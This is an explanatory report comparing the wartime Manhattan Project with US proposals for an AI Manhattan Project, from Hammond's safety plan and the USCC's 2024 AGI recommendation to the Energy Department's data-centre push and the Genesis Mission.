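# Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project in the United States: what they ask for and how the parties frame them

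## What was the Manhattan Project, and which of its features do people want for AI?

The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help. Since 2023, officials, legislators and commentators of both US parties have called for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial intelligence (AI). Some want public money for power plants, data centres and science. Others want the government to run the research itself and build AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Whether the comparison fits depends on which part of the wartime programme a speaker has in mind.

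Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at least as well as people across all or nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, although the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI in general. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in chips or, for a single training run, in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. Private firms like these do most of the work on advanced AI and own what they make, whereas in 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry for the government to join, fund or take over.

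### How the Army built the bomb

Government research on nuclear fission began in 1939, after Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. The research stayed small for two years. Wellerstein's encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project* puts all US spending on fission from 1939 to 1941 at about $15 million, compared with $2.5 million a day spent by the Army in 1944. In the summer of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, recommended a crash effort after British calculations persuaded him that a bomb could be built during the war. Roosevelt gave most of the work to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps names its districts after places, so it called the new one the Manhattan Engineer District because its first offices were in New York.

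General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had helped build the Pentagon, took command in September 1942. A Military Policy Committee oversaw the work, with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. Groves ran the programme largely through contracts. Physicists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley worked out ways to make the bomb's fuel, and industrial firms then built factories that used their methods. DuPont built and operated the reactors at Hanford in Washington state. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Union Carbide ran one uranium plant and Tennessee Eastman ran another, which Stone & Webster had designed and built. More than two dozen universities took part.

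The arrangement caused friction, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Department of Energy history. DuPont's managers at first resisted Groves and told him they doubted anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945. The Chicago scientists were disappointed that a private company would build and operate the plants based on their research.

Groves's programme had barely moved beyond planning in late 1942, but by June 1944 its contractors employed 125,310 people. Writers usually cite that figure, but it leaves out many people who worked on the bomb, because turnover was high. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) estimates from a once-secret personnel report that the total by the end of the war was about half a million, or roughly one American in 250.

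The total cost from 1942 to 1946 was $2.2 billion, about $22 billion in 2008 prices. In the peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 comparison for members of Congress. (A note there gives 1946 as the peak year. This looks like a slip, since the project's monthly accounts add up to $939 million for 1944 and only $281 million for 1946.)

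Very little of this money went to Los Alamos, the laboratory people now associate with the bomb. The breakdown below comes from *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of the Brookings think tank's audit of US nuclear weapons.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
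| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bomb | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | University and other laboratories | $70 million | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water, overhead | Supplies and administration | $167 million | 9% |

A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a runaway chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is fissile, and separating it from the rest takes enormous plants. Plutonium, the alternative, has to be made in a reactor. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work at scale, so the government paid for several at once. The physicists' laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos accounted for only about a twentieth of the budget.

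The project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in what it called the Trinity test, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project had a single goal, to build the weapon, and a single customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service treats these two facts as the main reason why the project is a poor guide for energy policy, which has several, sometimes conflicting goals and depends on private customers to make a technology succeed. Much of this applies to AI too, because frontier AI companies sell general-purpose products to businesses and the public, and the military is one customer among many. A call to build AGI first is closer to the wartime goal than a call for better energy is, but the Trinity test showed beyond dispute that the bomb worked, whereas people could disagree about whether an AI system can do "all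 or nearly all mental tasks".

### What Congress did with the result

After the war Congress had to decide who would control the new atomic industry. An early proposal, the May-Johnson bill, provided for military oversight, and many of the scientists who had made the bomb campaigned politically against the bill, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Army handed over its atomic plants, materials and weapons to the Commission at the start of 1947. The armed forces kept a liaison committee, and the Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

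Congress made the Commission, a civilian government agency, the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the Commission title to all fissile material in the country, including any that private laboratories lawfully made later, and promised to compensate the owners. Private companies could still operate the Commission's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Inventors could no longer patent inventions useful only for making fissile material or nuclear weapons.

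The rules on information went further than ordinary military secrecy. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission cleared the data for publication. This applied no matter who produced the data, so a physicist's idea could be secret as soon as it was written down, even if the physicist had no government contract. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death, if the jury recommended it. Contractors could not give employees access until the FBI had investigated them.

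Yet the same statute directed the Commission to support private research and listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims. Congress was trying to keep a state monopoly over the dangerous material while leaving room for a civilian industry around it. It later loosened the monopoly, and in 1964 it removed its finding that public ownership of all such material was essential to national security, according to notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces. The Commission closed in 1975. The Department of Energy traces its origins through the Commission to the Manhattan Project, and since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a programme to build a national AI platform for science.

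### Five features a speaker may be borrowing

The Manhattan Project combined large public spending, priority access to scarce materials, central direction of research, secrecy, and state ownership of the results. A government can adopt any of these features without the others. An infrastructure programme provides public money, land, permits or power for AI while companies and universities still choose their own research. It requires only spending and perhaps priority access to scarce materials. A government-run project also requires the state to direct the research and to own the results or have equivalent control over them.

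Large public spending is the loosest of the five features and the one people borrow most often. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found calls for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements, and complained that the name should mean more than a big government investment. A 2009 bill in Congress, the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, would have set up a commission and offered cash prizes for better cars, biofuels and fusion reactors, which is close to the opposite of how Groves worked. The House rejected it by 256 votes to 172. For AI, this feature means spending on grants, data centres and power stations. The original project is also a warning about budgets, since Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost.

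Priority for scarce materials is a legal power, and it can matter more than money when supplies are short. During the war every important order carried a rating, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. According to the Army's own account, by the Manhattan District (1947), the project's general rating began at AA-3 in July 1942, kept no higher than that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention, and rose to AA-1 two years later. From September 1942, however, the project could assign the overriding rating of AAA to orders that needed it. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, considered that power a turning point, he said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant’s Interview*.

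The project also obtained resources by means other than priority ratings. To save copper, it borrowed silver from the Treasury for the magnets at Oak Ridge. A physicist interviewed by Inside Science calculated that the silver would make a cube 35 feet on each side. To obtain land, the government used wartime powers of compulsory purchase, and some families had 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* Electricity is the resource with the most obvious parallel in AI, but histories differ widely on how much the project used. Gosling says Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the nation's power at the end of the war, while Wellerstein's encyclopedia article gives about 1%. For AI, the scarce goods would be chips, electrical equipment and power. The present-day tools for securing such goods are the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the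 president put government orders first and fund or direct industrial production for national defence, and the DX rating, the highest priority that the Pentagon can give an order.

Central direction of research means that officials decide which lines of work continue. In November 1942 the Military Policy Committee compared four ways of making fissile material. It cancelled the centrifuge and moved the other three to full-scale plants without a pilot stage, although the Columbia group behind one of them had not yet produced any enriched uranium. In the summer of 1944, after it became clear that plutonium from reactors would not work in the planned bomb design, Robert Oppenheimer reorganised all of Los Alamos around a different one. None of this required the researchers to be civil servants. An AI project could likewise leave engineers on the payroll of Google or OpenAI while a federal director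 chose which models they trained and how.

Secrecy shaped the rest of the programme. Women at Oak Ridge turned dials to keep needles in range without knowing that they were enriching uranium. Most of Congress did not know about the project either. Bush feared that defending the budget before a committee would expose the secret, and officials turned away inquisitive members. According to Wellerstein, they eventually told a small group of politicians so that the group would approve more money and keep other members quiet. Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves decide quickly and ignore ordinary politics. Wellerstein argues that the same lack of scrutiny hid cost overruns and the drift from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. The two accounts are compatible, since secrecy produced both the speed and the lack of oversight. It did not keep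 out Soviet spies. For AI, secrecy would mean classified research, security clearances and tight protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It is also hard to reconcile with a public campaign, because nobody could have called openly for the original project.

State ownership of the result would change more for AI companies than any other feature of the project. The United States owned the bombs and, by law after 1946, the fissile material and the plants that made it. It did not own DuPont or Union Carbide, which remained private contractors. Owning the result therefore differs from nationalisation, which transfers a company, or control of it, to the state. A government could own a model that a contractor had trained for it without taking over the contractor, or it could buy a minority of a company's shares without controlling any of its models. In 1946 Congress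 claimed an industry that taxpayers had almost entirely paid for, whereas a similar law for AI would apply to models that private firms have built with their investors' money and already sell.

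## What did the first proposals ask for?

From early on, people used the phrase "AI Manhattan Project" in two opposite senses. Former deputy secretary of energy Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that many were asking whether the government needed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, either to advance the technology or to keep it within safe limits. Five proposals made between May 2023 and November 2024 cover both senses, and only the last asked Congress to fund a race to AGI.

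### A safety project, a forecast and a draft order

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, wrote *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) for Politico in May. The White House had just called in technology executives to press them on the safety of their new AI products. Hammond worried most about a superintelligent machine that people could not control, and he thought there was little time to prepare. His follow-up post, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), repeats the forecasts behind this view. Two years earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, around 2040. By May 2023 they expected it in 2026, and a "strong" version, which would also have robotic abilities, five years later.

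Hammond wanted the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on common safety rules. The government would own highly secure data centres, cut off from the internet, where companies would have to train and test their riskier models. Companies would also have to work together on safety research. Although the plan was meant to improve safety, it involved more state control over companies than some later calls to race ahead.

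Ten days after Hammond's essay, Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" that would gather leading researchers to work out how to build safe AI before anyone built AGI. Both pieces invoked the urgency of the Manhattan Project, but neither proposed building a weapon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the comparison much more literally. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the path to superintelligence. Its chapter "The Project" is mostly a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that the government would not let one try. He thought the companies might remain formally private and work under defence contracts, or in a joint venture between the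 government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories, with the core researchers at a secure site.

He also thought this would be better than leaving the work to private laboratories, because they could not protect their models from Chinese spies and because a technology with that much military power needed a proper chain of command. The chapter describes a government-run project in more detail than any of the other four proposals does, but it came with no bill or budget for Congress to consider.

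The following month the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order on AI for a possible second term. The draft would have launched "a series of Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, but the Post described no single effort to reach AGI. It would also have begun an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and set up "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Industry would thus have led the checking of its own models, whereas Hammond wanted the government to compel the companies. The campaign did not adopt the draft. The AI order that Trump signed in January 2025 called for an action plan and a review of the Biden administration's policies, but it launched no Manhattan Projects.

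### What the USCC recommended

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), dated 19 November, recommends, as the first of 32 recommendations, that Congress "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

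The Commission then defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. A contractor could not tell from this definition when the job was finished. The wording seems to have changed after publication. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the Commission at the time as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the text on the Commission's website now has "surpass".

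The Commission named two steps for Congress to take. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, so that it could hire leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually votes money for one year at a time, and a federal agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet provided. A company that needs several years to build and pay off a data centre wants a longer commitment, which a multiyear contract can provide.

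The other step was to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A DX order goes ahead of all others, as Groves's AAA orders did. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, listed what this could cover in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The government would be first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, the chips already running in American data centres, data-labelling services, electrical transformers and the models themselves. The rating would not let the government seize private property, but Ball thought it came close to giving it "command-and-control powers" over anything the project needed.

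The recommendation includes no budget, lead agency, director, deadline or safety conditions, and it doesn't specify who would own the finished system. On their own, multiyear contracts and priority orders could support an infrastructure programme in which companies keep choosing their own research. But the goal of "acquiring" AGI implies an owner, and a programme with a single technical goal needs somebody to decide which research serves it.

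All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and agreed that the AGI programme belonged among its ten most important recommendations. The letter sending the report to Congress records one vote on the whole document, so it doesn't show how strongly each member felt about AGI. Michael Kuiken says the idea was his. He had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who appointed him to the Commission. The two other commissioners who defended the recommendation in public were Randall Schriver, who had served in the Pentagon during Trump's first term, and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

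These three described the project differently. Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had both worked through contracts with industry. They had, but the Manhattan Project's contractors worked to the Army's plans and the government owned what they made, whereas a contract with an AI company might buy only the use of a model that the company keeps. Kuiken came closer to suggesting public ownership when the interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. He acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" but said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than see China's government get it.

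Helberg gave a much more modest example. He told Reuters that energy was a bottleneck for training large models and suggested that faster permits for data centres might show how government and business could work together. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported these remarks and noted that the Commission had stressed public-private partnerships without giving an investment strategy. Faster permits require no public research project. After listening to Helberg, a member of Congress could have voted for them in the belief that this was what the Commission wanted, whereas Kuiken's remarks would have led them to expect the government to end up with AGI.

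When Axios asked Schriver whether a race to AGI called for stronger rules, he replied that the new administration was not "completely allergic to regulations" in this field, but he was more worried about American complacency while China surged ahead. Some supporters wanted a firmer commitment to safety. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal agreed with the Commission that the country needed a Manhattan Project, but wanted it to put alignment first, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. That would have combined Hammond's purpose with the Commission's.

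### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He said that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power, and that China was trying to be first. The recommendation depends heavily on this claim about China, because its own wording is about "racing".

The Commission's published evidence on AI is in a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). According to its key findings, China was investing heavily in AI with "mixed success". The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and it and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips. Each country had some advantages in data. China wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles, data processing and decision-making. The findings also mention "numerous government-led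 and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, but they do not describe a Chinese programme to build AGI.

The chapter does offer some indirect support. It recounts how China built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national effort, Project 596, and how later state programmes paid for a supercomputer that was briefly the fastest in the world. A government with that history could plausibly start a crash programme for AGI. But the Commission also described China's results as mixed and listed "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among the country's problems. It did not explain why a large, federally directed American programme would avoid them.

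The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation on these grounds the day it appeared. He searched the nearly 800-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg's claim therefore had no support in the report he was presenting. Lovely asked Helberg for evidence but had received no reply by the time of publication.

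Lovely then looked at the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry. He compared the target with commercial forecasts for the world market and concluded that the plan looked like an ordinary one for industrial growth. The plan also calls for laws and ethical standards for AI, and the Communist Party had expressed concern about AI safety in a document of July 2024. Lovely compared the Commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials said the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

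He also found mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the text. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model".

The objection is a strong criticism of the report, because a body that asks Congress for a wartime effort should show that there is a race, and the Commission did not. It is much weaker as evidence about China, as Lovely partly conceded when he wrote that he was not claiming China was definitely not rushing to build AGI. A plan from 2017 is little evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted seven years later, after language models had changed most people's expectations. The technical mistakes are embarrassing, but they have no bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous in Chinese hands. The Commission also received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex, so its members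 may have known more than they published, though the public had no way to judge any such evidence.

Kuiken's argument did not need proof of a Chinese programme. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He said the United States should not wait for its intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument for precaution is easier to defend than Helberg's flat statement, but its weakness is that no evidence could count against it, since an adversary's silence is consistent with either a secret programme or none.

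The commissioners spoke shortly after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful", since the administration was considering tighter controls on chip exports. The model supported Kuiken's warning about surprises by showing that a Chinese firm could build very good AI, but it did not show that the Chinese state had decided to race for AGI.

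### The questions Ball wanted answered

Ball accepted that the Commission was well respected in Washington but complained that it had explained almost nothing. The recommendation's few lines were the report's fullest account of the policy, yet they could commit the government to spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ball doubted that nuclear weapons were the right comparison. Modern armed forces cannot operate without electricity or computers, but people think of these as technologies that make weapons possible, and few would think a "Manhattan Project" for electricity made sense. AGI might be similar. He also pointed out that several military uses discussed in the report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, were unlikely to depend on the large general-purpose models that the AGI companies were building.

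Ball also questioned how much computing power the project would need. He granted that Aschenbrenner had a better parallel than the bomb itself, since data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion would resemble the huge plants at Oak Ridge, but he was not sure that anyone would need data centres that large. According to the "scaling laws", a model gets better at predicting text as its size, data and computing power grow, but each further gain is smaller and costs far more than the last. Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. He also noted that OpenAI had begun to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone used it. That called for data centres near cities, while training could happen almost anywhere, and he asked whether the Defense Department would choose the right mix of data centres.

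Later events have weakened part of this argument. The demand for enormous data centres was real. In January 2025, two months after Ball wrote, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on them in the United States. But the money was to come from private investors, which strengthens Ball's question, in the same passage, about what the government would add. Companies were already competing to build these data centres by 2025, whereas no company in 1942 would have built the Manhattan Project's equivalent, a uranium plant, without the Army.

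His practical questions have lasted better:

- Who would lead the project, and would the government merge the leading AI companies to pool their resources?
- The companies were pursuing different technical approaches, so who would choose between them?
- Could the many foreign citizens who worked for these companies take part?
- Would the armed forces release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and a few partners?
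- How would the project fit with federal antitrust cases against some of the same companies, including the attempt to break up Google, which Ball called the largest owner of computing power in the world?

He also raised the possibility that the United States would lose. If both countries took central control of their chips and power, China might be able to concentrate its resources faster.

Kuiken made clear to Axios that he wanted contracts with existing companies. He left the rest to the executive branch, as advisory bodies normally do, but this meant that Congress had a goal and no plan. Groves had no settled method in 1942 either, but he commanded the programme and knew what the government would own at the end.

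Ball suspected that the recommendation was a trial balloon, added by some of the people behind the report to see how the public would react. As far as he could tell, "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, and the passage's style did not match the surrounding text. Kuiken's statement that he "put this idea on the table" shows that the commissioners did discuss it, so the passage was not simply slipped in. But a trial balloon is close to how Kuiken sees the Commission's job. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, he said that congressional staff deal with "the alligators closest to the boat", while the Commission looks for problems on the horizon and raises awareness of them. The AGI recommendation fits that description better than the one his colleague Leland Miller gave in the same interview. Miller said that staff often tell commissioners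 when the evidence will not support a claim, and he called the published work "evidence-based".

### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to legislators and officials, and Congress was busy with its main tax and spending bill. That bill became law in July 2025 and contained nothing like a Manhattan Project for AGI, though it did carry out the Commission's second recommendation of 2024, to end duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800.

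Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the other usual route for China policy is the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. It did not fund a race to build AGI.

The Commission then moved on to other priorities. Its members also adopted the 2025 report unanimously, but the first of its ten main recommendations was a new federal body to handle sanctions, export controls and similar tools, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. ANI's account of the main recommendations mentions no AGI programme. The closest thing to the earlier proposal was a request that Congress establish and fund a large initiative in quantum computing and related fields, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum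 tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. The Commission made nearly the same argument as before, that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would gain lasting economic and military advantages.

By 2026 the Commission was describing the competition differently. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper on China's open AI models published in March, kept the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary but mainly argued that China could gain an advantage by using AI in manufacturing. Chinese factories that use AI produce industrial data, which help improve the next systems. Open models need less computing power to be useful, so China could build this advantage even if American controls kept it from training the largest models. A Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to counter the advantage, which comes from using AI widely rather than from reaching one technical goal first.

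In August 2026 Kuiken, by then the Commission's vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation. He wanted Congress to study how the government could treat data as an economic asset. This account of the interview comes from *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese-language article on 观察者网, a Chinese news site hostile to the Commission.

Schriver was chairing the USCC when it published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, so two of the three people who had publicly defended the AGI project now led the body that had proposed it. The report has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, includes no programme to build AGI. It lists independent security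 checks and time-limited permits for Chinese open models in sensitive uses. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity that American customers needed. An "American Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data.

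## What do Republicans mean by an AI Manhattan Project?

Republicans in office have mostly used the phrase to mean an infrastructure programme. They want more power stations, quicker permits, public land for data centres and federal support for science, while private companies keep building the most advanced models. The most prominent officeholder to use the phrase this way is Chris Wright, a former fracking executive who became Trump's energy secretary in February 2025. His department grew out of the wartime Manhattan Project.

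Wright made the comparison within weeks. In Albuquerque on 25 February he told reporters that a second Manhattan Project was coming, "which is the very fast moving pace of AI", as Grover (2025) reported. Three days later, at Oak Ridge, he said the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and had to win this race as it had won the first, according to the Nashville radio station WPLN. In July he wrote on X that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", a post covered in The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. Wright used the term for the pace of AI in Albuquerque, and by July for a competition between countries. None of these remarks describes an organisation with a director, a budget and a finished product.

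The Oak Ridge visit gives a better idea of what Wright meant. He was there for a "1,000 Scientists AI Jam Session", which OpenAI hosted with nine of the department's national laboratories. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* lists Anthropic as a participant too. Scientists spent the day trying the companies' models on their own research problems and judging the answers, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman stood beside Wright at the news conference. The companies supplied the new technology and the government's scientists used it, which reversed the wartime division of labour.

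In his official statement that day, Wright said the United States would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance". The two Republican legislators with him also linked AI to energy in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). Senator Bill Hagerty said that winning would take computing power and energy, and that Tennessee had both. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee that funds the department, spoke of new nuclear power.

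### Power, permits and federal land

Nuclear power was the first policy Wright attached to the phrase. At Oak Ridge he said the department would promote nuclear energy there, mainly to supply AI, and he toured the nearby Clinch River site, where the Tennessee Valley Authority plans a small reactor. WUOT's *‘We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2’* (2025) reports that he also said there was no climate crisis and that Americans should not be afraid of using energy to win the "AI arms race". He had argued for producing more energy long before he took office, and the race gave him another reason. The reason is fair, since large data centres need a great deal of electricity, but someone could accept it and still disagree with him about the climate.

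Then, in April 2025, the department named 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centres, and Wright called the AI race the next Manhattan Project in his statement for the announcement. In July it chose four of them: Oak Ridge, the Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Three of the four had once enriched uranium or made plutonium for the government, which gives the comparison some historical basis. The department invited private developers to build data centres and power plants on the sites, whereas in 1942 the government took land from private owners for its own plants.

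Permitting followed the same pattern. On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and for the power plants and lines that serve them. Groves could override other claims on labour and materials because the country was at war and his project had a priority rating. Wright's version removes steps that the government had imposed, but companies still have to find their own turbines, transformers and chips.

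Most of the money is private as well. On the day of Wright's July post, Trump announced at a summit in Pittsburgh that 20 companies, including Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and the investment firm Blackstone, would invest $92 billion in data centres and energy. That is more than twice the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, though the companies may not invest all of it.

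The data-centre build-out also created a political problem that the wartime project never had, because voters can see it and they pay electricity bills. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House, promising to protect households from higher bills caused by data centres. Trump had asked the companies for the pledge, whereas a wartime government could have rationed electricity. He said that bills would fall, Fox News reported.

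### What the Genesis Mission is

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project that the administration has created. Trump set it up on 24 November 2025 through an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order makes this comparison once, in its opening section, and only in terms of urgency and ambition. Its later clauses do not create a secret programme, set a single weapon-like goal or mention AGI.

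Officials also used more than one comparison. A White House release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo programme as the inspiration, and Wright cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Apollo is arguably the better match because it was a civilian programme that the government carried out in public.

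The order's purpose is to apply AI to science. Federal laboratories hold the world's largest collection of scientific datasets, built up over decades, and the department is to use them to train AI models for particular sciences. It must put these models on one secure system, the American Science and Security Platform, along with:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure cloud computing;
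- AI agents, which are programs that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, to explore designs, judge experimental results and automate routine work;
- simulation and prediction tools;
- federal, public and privately owned data, under rules on secrecy, privacy and intellectual property;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The White House describes the result as a "closed-loop" platform. In materials science, for example, a model might predict that a certain alloy will resist heat, an agent would plan the test, and a robotic laboratory would make a sample and measure it. The measurements would go back into the data, which should make the next prediction a little better. The loop is meant to run much faster than a researcher doing each step by hand. Within ten years, the Department of Energy wants US researchers and engineers to be twice as productive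 and their work to have twice the impact. It would be hard to tell when the Mission had reached that goal, because scientists have no agreed measure of productivity or impact.

Wright is responsible for carrying out the Mission, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The order sets a full timetable for their work.

| Days after the order | Date | What the order required |
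|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | A list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | A survey of available federal and industry computing |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | A first set of data and models, and a plan for adding more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | A review of robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | An attempt to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
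| One year | 24 November 2026 | The first annual report to the president |

The challenges had to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Once Kratsios has expanded the list, participating agencies must use the platform for research on those challenges. This gives officials some central direction because they choose the problems, as federal science agencies have always done, but the order gives no official a say over which models OpenAI or Google trains. In this report's terms, Genesis is an infrastructure programme that includes a government-run scientific platform, not a government-run project to build advanced AI.

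### Who pays for Genesis, and who owns the results

The order contains no budget. It states seven times that the work depends on money Congress has already provided. The only cost it assigns is for publishing the order, which the Department of Energy must pay. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted the missing budget and added that federal agencies had just made massive cuts to research grants.

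The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and build models with industry. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the Mission, and in March 2026 it offered a further $293 million for research on the challenges. The two announcements add up to less than 3% of the Manhattan Project's cost in 2008 prices. This share somewhat understates the effort, because the laboratories' ordinary budgets pay for many of the people and machines involved, but the effort is still far smaller than the Manhattan Project.

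Critics said that the administration was partly moving money around. They argued that it had cut earlier research programmes and that researchers who wanted funding now had to take up subjects Trump favoured. The physicist Angela Collier objected that applicants had only six weeks to write proposals, with little guidance. Supporters could reply that the urgency was deliberate, and that Groves did not wait for peer review when he ran the Manhattan Project. But this hurried competition covers dozens of scientific projects and does not lead to a single test like Trinity.

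Companies joined quickly. In December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Such memorandums state an intention to work together but usually commit neither side to spend anything, so they are far less binding than the Manhattan Project's wartime contracts.

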